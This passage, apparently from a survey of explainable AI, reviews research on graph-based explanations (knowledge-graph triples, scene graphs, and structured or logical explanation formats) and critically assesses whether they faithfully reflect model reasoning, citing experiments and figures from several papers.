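The low human ratings are weaker evidence against the paths, because they measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. Chan and colleagues measured the paths' influence on the model more directly, in part by deleting paths and seeing how the model's confidence changed. Ten people then rated how useful the paths were for reaching the model's answer, on a scale from 0 to 2. The most influential paths averaged 1.09, the middle group 1.22 and the least influential 1.06, so the raters, who barely agreed with each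 other, could not tell which paths had mattered.

Chan and colleagues reply that human judgement may be the wrong standard and that a good explanation is one that improves a model. Training systems to focus on the influential parts of the graph raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA by up to 2.8 points. But with this reply, Chan and colleagues defend the explanations as training material and give up the original claim that users can learn from them why the system chose its answer.

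### Language models that answer from triples in the prompt

Current systems usually put the triples directly into a language model's prompt instead of using a separate graph network. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) tested how much the surrounding triples matter. Each of 125 questions came with 50 triples from Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph. On average, 23 of these formed the answer path, the facts needed to reach the answer. The others were distractors, true facts about related things.

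Canedo kept the answer path in place and replaced more and more of the distractors with triples from an unrelated question. Canedo prompted four language models to use only the supplied facts and to cite the triples they used. The table shows the answers' F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answers, and what Canedo calls evidence faithfulness.

| Distractors replaced | Answer F1 | Evidence faithfulness |
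|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.579 | 0.914 |
| 25% | 0.584 | 0.902 |
| 50% | 0.583 | 0.893 |
| 100% | 0.583 | 0.888 |

Answer quality stayed flat, with an estimated change of +0.003 (95% confidence interval −0.019 to +0.031). Evidence faithfulness, the share of cited triples that appear in the prompt, fell steadily. The name is misleading because a model can cite a triple from the prompt that had no influence on its answer.

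Canedo interprets the decline as models citing irrelevant triples more often. But under the stated definition, an irrelevant triple from the prompt would still count as a match, so the decline more likely means that models invented or garbled more citations. About 86 in 1,000 citations had no match before the replacement, and about 112 after it. Canedo gives no confidence interval for this change. Canedo also compared seven ways to write the triples, and the one with the highest answer accuracy (0.589) had the lowest citation quality (0.796).

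Unlike the older systems on OpenBookQA, these models depended heavily on the graph's contents. When Canedo replaced the whole graph, including the answer path, with one from another question, F1 fell to 0.005. With a prompt that also allowed the models to use their own knowledge, it fell only to 0.231. Nearly all the remaining score came from questions that the models could already answer without a graph; F1 was 0.551 on these and 0.006 on the others. A model with a graph in its prompt may therefore still answer from memory and cite triples that merely fit the answer.

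Removing part of the graph tests its influence more directly than asking for citations does. *KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) deletes concepts, relations or whole triples from a retrieved path and checks whether the answer changes. One question asks the system to classify the condition of a baby whose lungs are underdeveloped because missing kidneys caused too little amniotic fluid. The system retrieved a path that links the lungs to the low fluid through persistent high blood pressure in the lungs, and answered "an association". Without the blood pressure node, it answered "a sequence", the standard medical term.

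The path did influence the answer, but it made the answer worse. The system's explanation for users still describes the blood pressure condition as the most important one for answering the question and doesn't mention that it misled the model. Deletion can also mislead. Removing a node leaves a relation with nothing on one side, and the answer may change because the input no longer makes sense.

### A classifier that sees only triples

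A model given both text and a graph may ignore the graph. In *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026) therefore withheld both sentences from the part of their NLI system that chooses the label.

In their example, the premise is "Two young girls are playing soccer in a park while their coach watches." The hypothesis is "The children are outdoors", and the correct label is entailment. The system has four stages:

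1. *Splitting.* A language model breaks each sentence into statements with one fact each. The premise becomes three statements: that two young girls are playing soccer, that they are in a park, and that their coach is watching them. The hypothesis is already a single statement.
2. *Extraction.* A second language model, Qwen3.5-9B, turns each statement into triples. The software lets it choose only from 28 ConceptNet relations.
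3. *Adding knowledge.* A program searches ConceptNet for facts that link concepts found only in the premise to concepts found only in the hypothesis, either directly or through one other concept. It also adds a few facts about each concept.
4. *Classification.* A small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, reads all the triples as one line of text and predicts the label.

For this pair, the classifier receives twelve triples and correctly predicts entailment:

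| Triple | Source | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| (girl, HasProperty, two) | premise | there are two girls |
| (girl, HasProperty, young) | premise | the girls are young |
| (girl, CapableOf, play) | premise | the girls are playing |
| (soccer, ReceivesAction, play) | premise | the game is soccer |
| (play, AtLocation, park) | premise | the game takes place in a park |
| (coach, CapableOf, watch) | premise | a coach is watching |
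| (girl, ReceivesAction, watch) | premise | the coach is watching the girls |
| (girl, HasA, coach) | premise | the coach is theirs |
| (child, AtLocation, outdoors) | hypothesis | the children are outdoors |
| (girl, IsA, child) | ConceptNet | girls are children |
| (park, AtLocation, outdoors) | ConceptNet | parks are outdoors |
| (soccer, AtLocation, park) | ConceptNet | people play soccer in parks |

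Some triples are easy to misread. In ConceptNet, CapableOf normally describes what something can do, but here it means that the girls are actually playing. The list also omits the statement that the girls are in the park. It gives the park as the location of the game, so a reader has to infer that the girls are there too.

Fixed rules ensure that the same fact takes the same form in both graphs. For example, "the book was written" and "someone wrote the book" must produce the same triple. Boufouss and colleagues developed these rules after language-model judges reviewed 36 items and found recurring mistakes, including triples that mixed up who did something and who it was done to.

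### The price of interpretability

To measure what this design costs, the researchers trained the same small classifier on the original sentences. They define the difference as the price of interpretability:

price = accuracy with text − accuracy with triples

They used SNLI, the source of e-SNLI's sentence pairs, and the harder ANLI. ANLI's premises are passages of several sentences. People wrote its hypotheses to fool strong models, in three rounds of increasing difficulty.

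| Test set | Text (%) | Triples (%) | Price (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 91.6 | 89.7 | 1.9 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 70.4 | 56.5 | 13.9 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 57.2 | 46.2 | 11.0 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 55.3 | 46.3 | 9.0 |

The loss of accuracy from using triples on SNLI is small and uncertain. Three training runs with triples scored between 89.2% and 90.4%, and the researchers trained the text model only once. The loss on ANLI is larger when measured against guessing, which would be right about a third of the time. With triples, the classifier kept only 54% to 63% of the text model's advantage over guessing on ANLI, compared with about 97% on SNLI.

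Much of the loss comes from details that the relations cannot express. "Since 1953" and "in 1953" produce the same triple. No relation expresses "taller than" or "at least three", and none distinguishes a fact from a person's belief. Photo captions rarely depend on such details, but ANLI's hypotheses often do. The splitting model also got stuck repeating itself on 7% of ANLI sentences, and the program that cleans up the repetition may delete real facts.

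To test whether the classifier needed more practice with triples, the researchers added about 600,000 training pairs from two other datasets. Accuracy on ANLI rose by an average of 0.6 points, though it fell slightly in the third round. They conclude that the representation causes the gap, not a shortage of data. However, the same models extracted the new triples, so the gap could come from extraction mistakes as well as the limits of the format.

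The classifier scored 92.1% on SNLI with both text and triples, compared with 91.6% with text alone. Boufouss and colleagues take this to mean that the two complement each other. The difference is about 49 of the 9,824 test pairs and comes from one run of each model, so it could be due to chance. Combining them also brings back the original problem, because nobody can tell whether the model used the triples.

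### What the triples guarantee

The triples-only design lets a person inspect everything the classifier received about a sentence pair. Boufouss and colleagues list three things to check: whether each statement follows from its sentence, whether each triple follows from its statement, and whether the linking facts from ConceptNet justify the inference. A person can check all three without running the model, then correct any wrong triple and run the classifier again. Editing a model's free-text justification, by contrast, does not change what the model based its answer on.

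The work could be considerable, since the system can add up to 80 ConceptNet facts to one pair. The researchers have not measured how easily people can read the triples, or whether people can fix wrong predictions by editing them. Nor have they checked the extracted triples against a reference, so the number of extraction errors is unknown. The classifier cannot recover from these errors because it does not receive the text.

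The list of triples also does not show how the classifier uses them. In the soccer example, the researchers say that the entailment depends on the ConceptNet facts that girls are children and parks are outdoors. Yet the system scored 89.5% on SNLI without any ConceptNet facts, while the full version scored 89.2% in a comparable run. The classifier is a language model and probably learned such facts in training. An inspector could approve (girl, IsA, child) when the prediction would have been the same without it. The classifier might also rely on the giveaway words in SNLI's hypotheses, since many of them remain in the triples. A simulatability test could show whether people can predict the classifier's answers from the triples.

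*ProoFVer* (2021), a forerunner that checks claims against evidence, makes this last step transparent. A language model matches parts of the claim with parts of the evidence and labels each match with a logical relation. A fixed procedure then derives the verdict from these labels alone. In the soccer example, it might match "children" with "girls" and "outdoors" with "in a park". In both matches, the evidence implies the claim, so the verdict is that the evidence supports it. If the claim were that the children are indoors, "indoors" and "in a park" would exclude each other, and the verdict would be that the evidence refutes the claim.

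The proof also keeps the original words. *QA-NatVer* (2023), a successor, argues that translating sentences into a formal representation is error-prone and that the result is hard for non-experts to read. The same criticism applies to (girl, CapableOf, play). *ProoFVer* describes its proofs as faithful by construction. This is true of the step from the labels to the verdict, which a reader can repeat by hand. But a neural network assigns the labels based on both texts, and the proof does not show why it assigned them.

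## Scene graphs as explanations of answers about images

When a question concerns a photograph, the facts behind the answer are in the picture, and a scene graph puts them into words as triples. Krishna and colleagues, who built Visual Genome, give the example of an image of a man in a carriage and the question "What vehicle is the person riding?" Two triples explain the answer, a horse-drawn carriage:

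- riding(man, carriage)
- pulling(horse, carriage)

A list of the objects alone would also fit an image of a man on horseback beside a carriage, so the explanation depends on the relations. Visual Genome also marks each object's place in the image with a box, so a reader can look there and accept or reject each triple. The graph doesn't include the fact that a carriage is a vehicle, but any reader can supply it.

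### The work behind Visual Genome

More than 33,000 crowd workers contributed to Visual Genome through about 800,000 small tasks. Collection took six months and followed 15 months of trials. Workers could earn $6 to $8 an hour if they worked without breaks. The average image has 21 objects and 18 relations between them.

Krishna and colleagues collected free text first, because workers who had to produce graphs directly tended to choose easy relations such as wearing(man, shirt), whereas workers describing an image in their own words started with whatever stood out most. Each worker drew three boxes on an image and described what was in them, and further workers added descriptions until there were 50. A program rejected descriptions that were too similar to earlier ones. Other workers then turned each description into a small graph. They extracted in(woman, shorts) and behind(woman, man)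 from "woman in shorts is standing behind the man", and recorded that the woman is standing. Three workers voted on each annotation and two of them had to agree, except for objects, which had a faster check.

Visual Genome derived its scene graphs from sentences that people wrote freely. It has an average of 17 questions and answers per image, so one graph can help explain many answers. This spreads the cost of making the graph over those answers. Saeidi and colleagues also spread their costs by reusing one set of questions for every case under a policy.

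### Sentences from graphs that already exist

Once a graph exists, a program can turn it into text at almost no cost. Ghosh, Burachas and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Visual Question Answering Using Scene Graphs*, did this for a system that answers questions about images, without collecting any explanations from people. The system has an attention layer, which weights the parts of the image as it works out an answer. A program takes the descriptions that Visual Genome's workers wrote for regions of the image and scores each one:

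score = attention on the region × relevance of the text × √(length of the text) × 1 / log(area of the region)

A language model estimates a description's relevance from its likelihood given the question and answer. The last two factors favour detailed descriptions of small regions. The program then puts "The picture shows:" in front of the best descriptions.

For the question "What is this game?" and the answer "Tennis", the top five descriptions included "a tennis player hitting a ball" and the less helpful "a blue and white tennis shoe". A second version, for graphs without descriptions, uses only objects and relations. To explain the answer that a photograph was taken in an office, it listed a keyboard with keys, a filing cabinet with a drawer, a bag on a desk and several other things, including both "cable on floor" and "cables on floor". The reader has to work out which of these suggest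 an office.

Four raters from the research group judged nearly 2,000 explanations for about 220 questions. They compared the full method with a version that ignored attention, without knowing which was which. The full method had a better relevance score for 52% of the questions and a worse one for 28%, and the two tied on the rest. It also ranked its first relevant explanation higher for 55% of the questions and lower for 30%.

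A panel of four colleagues is small, and the comparison shows only that attention improves the choice of descriptions. It gives little evidence about faithfulness, because the system worked from the pixels, while people who had looked at the same image wrote the descriptions. If the system mistook the racket for a bat, the explanation could still mention "a red and silver tennis racket".

### Explanations by the million

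Graphs can also produce training data. Salewski, Koepke and colleagues (2022), in *CLEVR-X*, generated explanations for CLEVR, an older set of questions about computer-drawn scenes of boxes, balls and cylinders. Each image comes with a full scene graph, and each question comes with a small program that computes the answer from the graph. One question asks how many cyan objects are to the right of a purple metallic ball. The explanation takes three steps:

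1. *Tracing.* The question's program runs on the graph, and the software records what it finds: the purple ball, then the objects to its right, then the cyan ones among them. Only one cylinder is left, so the answer is 1.
2. *Filtering.* The software drops properties that don't matter, such as the cylinder's size.
3. *Writing.* A template turns the rest into a sentence about "a cyan cylinder which is on the right side of the purple metallic ball".

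Salewski and colleagues produced 3,645,137 explanations for 849,948 questions by varying the templates, synonyms and order of objects. That is more than six times the number of explanations in e-SNLI, but their whole dataset uses only 96 different words.

A group of 134 people checked samples of these explanations in two tasks. In the first, they chose between a complete explanation and one that left out a necessary object. They were right 92.2% of the time, against 50% for guessing, but only 77.0% of the time when the question compared two counts. In the second, they picked the explanation that matched the image and were right 92.5% of the time. Most of the generated sentences are therefore readable, though the complicated ones are harder to understand.

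Two existing models, FM and PJ-X, then learned to answer the questions and write explanations. The table compares their BLEU-4 scores with those on two datasets of human-written explanations. The scores for the trained models cover only questions they answered correctly.

| Model | CLEVR answers correct (%) | BLEU-4, CLEVR-X | BLEU-4, VQA-X | BLEU-4, e-SNLI-VE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FM | 80.3 | 78.8 | 23.1 | 8.2 |
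| PJ-X | 63.0 | 87.4 | 22.7 | 7.3 |
| Random explanation from the training data | 3.6 | 10.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

PJ-X's explanations scored higher, but it gave far more wrong answers. Part of its lead may come from how the explanations were scored, if the questions it got right were the easier ones.

Word-overlap metrics may not measure factual correctness on CLEVR-X, although Salewski and colleagues argue that they do because the dataset's language is so uniform. In the table, a random explanation on CLEVR-X scores higher than either trained model does on e-SNLI-VE. If a model wrote "left" for "right" in the sentence about the cyan cylinder, the sentence would be false but would still score about 82 out of 100 against the original, more than FM's average. A program that checked each statement against the scene graph would catch the error.

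*GQA-REX* applies the same approach to real photographs. *REX* (Chen and Zhao, 2022) generated the dataset's 1,040,830 explanations from scene graphs and question programs. To answer "Is the plate on the table both dirty and silver?", the program finds the table, then the plate on it, and tests the two properties separately. The explanation is that the plate is dirty but not silver. A pointer to a region of the image replaces the word "plate" in the explanation, so software can check whether a model refers to the right object.

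Chen and Zhao's model scored 68.0 for pointing to the right regions, compared with 33.5 for the better of two earlier designs. Its answers were only about one point more accurate (66.2% against 65.2%), so a model can get much better at showing its evidence with little gain in accuracy. It also scored higher on wording, including on SPICE, a metric that compares scene graphs extracted from the sentences.

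The explanations are also useful for training. A model trained first to write them and then on only 10% of the answers reached 61.9% accuracy. Without the explanations, accuracy was 51.8% with the same share of answers and 64.1% with all of them. However, an explanation such as "dirty but not silver" practically contains the answer, so explanations reduce the need for training answers by less than these figures suggest.

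### What the graphs leave out

Unlike the questions people ask about photographs, CLEVR's questions were designed so that they could be answered from a graph. In *Visual Question Answering*, Wu, Teney and colleagues (2016) checked whether the answer to each question in Visual Genome appeared among the words in that image's graph. It did for 40.02% of the questions. Another 7% had numbers as answers, which the researchers set aside, and the remaining 53% had answers missing from the graph. The table gives some of the most common ones.

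| Question word | Answers missing from the graph |
|---|---|
| What | white, wood, metal |
| Where | street, zoo, kitchen |
| When | daytime, night, winter |
| Why | to hit ball, safety, remembrance |
| How | sunny, cloudy, happy |

Annotators could have filled some of these gaps with more effort, by recording more colours and materials or labelling the whole scene as a kitchen. Answers to "why" questions are harder to include because they concern purposes and reasons, which are not objects in the picture.

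Krishna and colleagues also built the graphs in a way that excluded such content. Workers made no graph for "it is a sunny day" because the sentence names no object. The verification stage removed vague, subjective and opinionated statements, such as "This person seems to enjoy the sun" and "room looks dirty". These rules make the graphs more reliable, but people often rely on such judgements about feelings, conditions and consequences when they explain an answer.

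Text generated from a graph has the same gaps, since a template can only include what the graph contains. When asked why a woman is holding a racket, with the answer "To hit the ball", one of Ghosh and colleagues' better explanations was "a woman hitting a tennis ball", which describes the action but leaves the reader to infer the purpose. In VQA-X, by contrast, a person explained that a photograph could be from the early 1950s because it is black and white and the cars are designs from that decade. A scene graph could list the cars, but using them to date the photograph requires knowledge about cars.

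Wu and colleagues tried to fill the gaps by looking up every object in ConceptNet and two other knowledge bases. For instance, a clear blue sky implies daytime, and an oven suggests a kitchen. The share of answers found in the expanded graphs rose to 79.58%. This probably overestimates how many answers the graphs could explain, because the added facts bring in many new words, and some will match an answer by chance. Even when a match isn't due to chance, the graph may contain the answer without giving a reason for it.

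Later systems combine the two kinds of graph in a similar way. *KG-ViP* (2026) merges a scene graph with commonsense facts and removes objects irrelevant to the question. Its results were substantially worse when the model received the two graphs separately.

### Can people use the graphs to predict mistakes?

In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) tested several forms of explanation on 90 people in six groups of 15. Participants saw an image and a question and predicted whether a system would answer correctly. They then saw the correct answer and the system's top five answers. The researchers left out yes-or-no and counting questions. Each participant completed as many trials as they could in an hour.

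| Group | What participants saw | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Control | no explanation | 4,124 |
| Spatial attention | a map of where the system focused | 1,826 |
| Active attention | the same map, which users could redraw to change the answer | 1,021 |
| Object attention | the objects that contributed most | 1,435 |
| Semantic | boxes, a scene graph and text | 1,261 |
| All | every form of explanation | 846 |

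The scene graph came from Visual Genome and was reduced to the objects the system had focused on. Users could select an object in the graph to see its box in the image. The text came from Ghosh and colleagues' method. All the groups that received explanations alternated between blocks of five trials with explanations and blocks of five without.

Explanations improved people's predictions when the system was wrong (p < 0.0001), but the improvement was not statistically significant when the system was right (p = 0.061). This pattern is useful because spotting errors is a main reason to consult an explanation. However, the p-values may overstate the evidence, because the researchers used a chi-squared test, which assumes independent observations, and each person made dozens or even hundreds of predictions.

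Participants' own ratings were a poor guide to which explanations to trust. Those who rated an explanation as more helpful made better predictions when the system was right, but worse ones when it was wrong.

Showing everything at once brought no further benefit. In interviews, some participants said there was too much information or the explanations conflicted. Participants who saw explanations also completed fewer trials. People in the control group averaged 275 in the hour, compared with 84 in the semantic group and 56 in the group that saw everything, although the latter two groups spent some of that time rating the explanations.

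The study can't show what the scene graph contributed, because no group saw it without the boxes and text. People had also made the graph by hand, so it was more accurate than any the system could have produced. A graph that a model generates may contain the same mistakes as its answer.

### Models that write the graph before answering

Newer systems generate their own graphs, so they can explain answers about images that nobody has annotated. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Visual Commonsense Answering and Explaining with Generative Scene Graph Constructing*, built a system called G2 on a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B. It works in three stages:

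1. The model receives an image and a list of its objects, and writes triples that relate them. It learned to do this from Visual Genome.
2. A separate model estimates how well each triple fits the image, and G2 gives more weight to the triples that fit best.
3. The model reads the question, the image and the weighted triples, and writes an answer with an explanation.

Yuan and colleagues tested G2 on VCR, a dataset of questions about film scenes. In one scene, several people sit at a table. Without a graph, the model answered that they were having a conversation because one was smiling and another was looking up. With the graph, it answered that they were eating dinner together because they were at a table with drinks on it, which was close to the human answer.

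| Measure | Without graph | With graph |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 11.8 | 13.3 |
| METEOR | 19.7 | 21.9 |
| CIDEr (word overlap, weighted towards informative words) | 51.7 | 57.7 |
| BERTScore | 89.9 | 91.1 |

The gains are consistent but hard to interpret, because *e-ViL* had found that three of these four metrics barely correlate with human judgement on VCR. Yuan and colleagues also had people judge 300 explanations of correct answers. The raters accepted 63.1% as full justifications and rejected only 5.4% outright, but they judged the complete system, so their ratings don't isolate the effect of the graph.

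G2's graphs miss many of the relations that people annotated. On Visual Genome, its top 20 triples recovered 23.2% of them and its top 100 recovered 44.8%, even though G2 had been given the objects. Its explanations can also include details that aren't in the graph. In one case, G2 answered that a woman was a police officer "because she is wearing a badge on her uniform". The graph had triples for her uniform, her tie and the book she held, but none for a badge. Yuan and colleagues see the graph and the model's view of the image as complementing each other, but a reader can't check such an explanation by checking the graph.

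Larger models can write a scene graph without special training. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) uses a common two-step prompt. The model first writes a graph of the objects, attributes and relations relevant to the question, then answers using both the image and the graph.

Graphs that focus on the question can be much more complete. For *SceneAlign* (2026), people checked 150 graphs generated by GPT-4o and found every relevant object and relation in all of them, along with some unnecessary objects. This is an easier standard than recovering everything in Visual Genome's annotations. *SceneAlign* argues that the unnecessary objects matter little because the model relies mainly on the image and question and treats the graph as "auxiliary guidance". If so, errors in the graph are less of a concern, but the case that the graph explains the answer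 is also weaker.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scene Graph Thinking*, trained models to refer to scene-graph objects throughout their reasoning. Whenever the model mentions an object, it gives the object's box and estimated distance. The training data consists of 120,000 examples that other models generated from scene graphs, and human experts found faults in fewer than 1% of a random sample. In a second stage of training, the model earns a reward with four parts:

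reward = objects match their boxes + objects are relevant + answer is correct + format is correct

Another model checks each box by looking at only that part of the image and deciding whether it shows the named object. Several relations can be true of the same two objects, so Yang and colleagues do not reward particular ones. This avoids the problem with EntailmentBank's single reference trees, but it means the relations are not checked directly. The method improved results on eight benchmarks. The rewards encourage the model to mention real and relevant objects, but the model could still reach its answer in a way the scene graph does not show.

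### Giving the model the wrong graph

Withholding the image is one way to make an answer depend on the graph. In *360° Image Perception with MLLMs* (2026), the model first tries to answer from the written graph alone. If the graph has too little information, the model must reply "CANNOT ANSWER", and it receives the image only after that reply. When it answers from the graph, a reader can inspect everything it was given about the scene, as with the triples-only classifier of Boufouss and colleagues.

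When a model receives both an image and its scene graph, researchers can test how much it relies on the graph by changing the graph. *Learning to Deny* (2026) shuffled the edges in graphs of actions in videos but kept the nodes. In some cases performance fell only slightly, which suggests that the models relied little on the graph or couldn't interpret it.

*How Well Do Vision-Language Scene Graphs Serve as Memory* (Pandey, Garg and colleagues, 2026) reports a fuller set of tests. In the main experiment, an agent walks through a simulated house while a 7-billion-parameter model writes a scene graph for each view. The model then answers multiple-choice questions from the combined graphs, with a blank image in place of the view. The original graphs contained only 24.1% of the visible object types and 1.1% of the relations. The researchers then improved the graphs with sharper images, a better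 prompt, corrections to common naming errors and more consistent room labels. They trained the model separately for each condition.

| Graphs given to the model | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 64.8 |
| Original | 71.4 |
| Improved | 75.9 |
| Perfect, from the simulator | 83.4 |

Better graphs led to better answers, so the model used them. But it answered 64.8% of the questions correctly without any graph, by learning which answers were likely, whereas random guessing would get 33%. The researchers also wrote fixed rules that answer from the graph alone and abstain when the evidence is missing. With the improved graphs, these rules answered only 37.4% of the questions correctly. Many of the trained model's correct answers therefore came with a graph that did not support them, at least under these rules.

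Removing doubtful objects raised the graphs' F1 score for object types from 48.8 to 56.3 but lowered the share of questions that the rules could answer from 36.2% to 35.2%, because some of the removed objects were needed. Pandey and colleagues had seen test results during development and call their findings exploratory. The improved room labels also relied on the simulator's record of when the agent passed through a door, which a real robot would have to estimate.

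They then tried real videos, with a different model, Qwen3-VL-8B, answering 2,362 questions.

| Input | Score |
|---|---|
| Video frames only | 47.3 |
| Frames and the scene's graph | 44.0 |
| Frames and another scene's graph | 43.8 |
| Graph only | 28.6 |

Adding the graph made the answers worse, and a graph of the wrong scene did no more harm than the right one. Presenting the correct graph as the explanation for these answers would therefore mean citing evidence whose content made no measurable difference to the overall score. The model had no training in reading such graphs, unlike the model in the simulated houses, and the researchers left out two of their four improvements. They suggest that the extra text may have lowered the score regardless of its content.

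## Asking a model to explain itself in a fixed format

The simplest way to get a structured explanation from a language model is to ask for one in the prompt. This needs no annotators, knowledge graph or scene graph, but the model has to solve the problem and satisfy the format in the same reply. Two experiments had different results on whether this makes its answers worse. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) asked four models to explain how they classified images, and accuracy fell as the format became more formal. In *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reason in a semi-structured format, and it did about as well as one trained on free-form reasoning.

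### From free text to logical axioms

In the image experiment, a model saw one or five labelled images of each of two to four classes, and then classified a new image. The images showed flowers, pets, textures and everyday objects. In one condition the model gave only a label. In the other four, the prompt put an explanation before the label and allowed no text outside the required format. An invented example shows how each format might explain that a photograph shows a sunflower and not an oxeye daisy:

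- *Free text:* The flower has yellow petals around a dark centre, whereas the daisies have white petals.
- *Features:* Yellow petals; dark centre.
- *Rules:* If the petals are yellow and the centre is dark, it is a sunflower. If the petals are white and the centre is yellow, it is an oxeye daisy. The image fits the rule for sunflowers.
- *Axioms:* A definition and two facts, written in description logic:
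  - `Sunflower ≡ hasVisualFeature(yellow petals) ⊓ hasVisualFeature(dark centre)`
  - `hasVisualFeature(query, yellow petals)`
  - `hasVisualFeature(query, dark centre)`

Description logic is a restricted form of logic for defining classes and stating what belongs to them. The restrictions ensure that a program can always work out what follows from a set of statements. Here "≡" means the two sides describe the same things, "⊓" means "and", and "query" is the new image. The definition and the two facts imply that the image shows a sunflower. Since some sunflowers are red, a reader can reject the definition without disputing the two facts about the image.

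Models could also write one-way statements such as `Sunflower ⊑ hasVisualFeature(yellow petals)`. In description logic, this means that every sunflower has yellow petals, but the prompt defined it to mean that images of the class "tend to have" the feature. A program that applied the standard meaning would therefore draw stronger conclusions than the prompt's definition supports. ConceptNet's relations had a similar problem with "usually" in the race track and yard example.

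### A small fall in accuracy, mostly from one model

The table shows the percentage of images that each model classified correctly.

| Format | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 VL 8B | Llama 4 Scout | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 96.9 | 94.4 | 95.1 | 88.5 | 93.8 |
| Free text | 97.2 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Features | 96.9 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 93.1 |
| Rules | 95.8 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 86.5 | 92.3 |
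| Axioms | 96.2 | 92.4 | 83.0 | 88.9 | 90.1 |

Asking for free text barely reduced mean accuracy, which fell at each step towards axioms. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues list 416 runs per condition, but their other figures imply 1,152 classifications per condition, so each run evidently tested one image from each class. On that count, the models classified 1,080 images correctly with a label only, 1,078 with free text and 1,038 with axioms. Qwen3 VL 8B accounts for 35 of the 42 fewer correct classifications with axioms than with a label only, and the other three models together account for 7, out of 864 images.

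The researchers don't report a significance test for this fall. A rough calculation that treats the classifications as independent gives a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the overall fall of 3.6 points is unlikely to be due to chance. For the three models other than Qwen, the fall is less than one standard error. The researchers do report tests for other comparisons, such as showing five examples of each class instead of one. That raised accuracy by 7.0 points (p = 2.0 × 10⁻¹³), nearly twice the difference between a bare label and axioms.

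Their conclusion that predicting with an explanation is harder than predicting alone is too broad. One small model had serious trouble with one notation, but Llama 4 Scout did slightly better with free text than without an explanation. On textures, it did best with axioms (86.1%, against 76.4% for a label only).

### How good the explanations were

GPT-5 thinking mini, another language model, rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. Three researchers also rated a sample of 192 explanations, with two of them scoring each one. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the model's ratings and the average human rating.

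| Quality | Free text | Features | Rules | Axioms | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the important content of the image | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.70 | 2.31 | 0.74 |
| Easy to understand | 4.95 | 4.99 | 4.92 | 3.97 | 0.73 |
| Follows the instructions | 4.70 | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.05 | 0.73 |
| Names features that separate the classes | 3.69 | 3.62 | 3.91 | 3.10 | 0.66 |
| Logically coherent | 4.84 | 4.89 | 4.72 | 2.97 | 0.62 |
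| Specific | 3.73 | 3.81 | 4.14 | 2.85 | 0.61 |
| Concise | 4.81 | 4.97 | 4.95 | 4.94 | 0.50 |
| Free of invented features | 4.46 | 4.81 | 4.77 | 4.40 | 0.38 |
| Counts things correctly | 4.68 | 4.68 | 4.37 | 4.20 | 0.23 |

Moderately structured explanations did well in this comparison. Rules were more specific than free text and better at naming the features that separate the classes, while plain lists of features contained fewer invented details. Axioms scored lowest on every quality except conciseness, though the scores in the last three rows are less reliable because the model and human raters agreed less on them.

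The rating criteria also favoured prose. A high coherence score required sentences that built on each other into a smooth deduction, but the axiom prompt told models not to use natural language in the part that states the conclusion. This mismatch probably explains some of the low scores. Qwen3 VL 8B's axioms had a more basic problem, averaging 1.06 for covering the content of the image and 1.09 for being specific, close to the minimum of 1. My guess is that the model copied placeholders for features, such as "F1", from the prompt's template without replacing them, which would lead to scores like these.

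Axioms are attractive because a program can check them, but the researchers left that to future work and used language models as judges. These models had trouble with the notation. A second judge, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, gave usable scores for only 588 of the axiom explanations, compared with at least 1,050 in each of the other formats. It often reached its output limit while working through the logic.

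The ratings were also less informative about whether the label was correct for axioms. The correlation between coherence and a correct label was 0.36 for free-text explanations but only 0.04 for axioms. For naming features that separate the classes, the correlation with a correct label was 0.21 for axioms and 0.30 to 0.35 for the other three formats. However, the judge could see the image and the predicted label, so it may have given lower ratings to explanations of labels it recognised as wrong, despite instructions not to.

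### A model trained to reason in named steps

Leng and colleagues used a less strict format. The model writes its reasoning as a series of steps in a notation that looks like Python code. Each step has inputs, outputs and a name from a small vocabulary for the task. The inputs and outputs can be any text, and no computer runs the steps.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, in two stages. First, it learned to imitate worked solutions in the new format. Then it attempted mathematics problems and medical calculations, and received rewards for correct answers and for keeping to the format.

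The medical calculations come from a cleaned version of MedCalcBench, a set of questions about patients' notes. Some require a formula, and others require a list of scoring rules, which the prompt supplies. One example is the SIRS score, which gives a point for each of four signs of inflammation throughout the body. An invented and shortened solution might run:

1. `analyze_input` reads the note and lists four rules: temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white blood cells.
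2. `evaluate_rule` takes a temperature of 39.1 °C and returns 1 point.
3. `evaluate_rule` takes a heart rate of 104 and returns 1 point.
4. `evaluate_rule` takes a normal white blood cell count and returns 0 points.
5. `accumulate_score` adds the points and returns 2.

The model has skipped the breathing rate. A program can detect this by comparing two numbers:

number of `evaluate_rule` steps = number of rules listed by `analyze_input`

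Here the numbers are 3 and 4, so the solution fails. Leng and colleagues call such a test a structured audit. It needs no reference answer or medical knowledge, but it doesn't show that the answer is wrong, because 2 would still be correct if the patient's breathing was normal.

### What the structured audits caught

The researchers wrote audits by hand for the two kinds of calculation and compared the accuracy of solutions that failed the audits with that of solutions that passed. The table gives a selection.

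| Task | Audit | Solutions that failed (%) | Correct when failing (%) | Correct when passing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | one data-extraction step per rule | 13.2 | 22 | 46 |
| Rules | data extracted for all rules | 13.4 | 22 | 47 |
| Rules | every rule evaluated | 14.0 | 21 | 47 |
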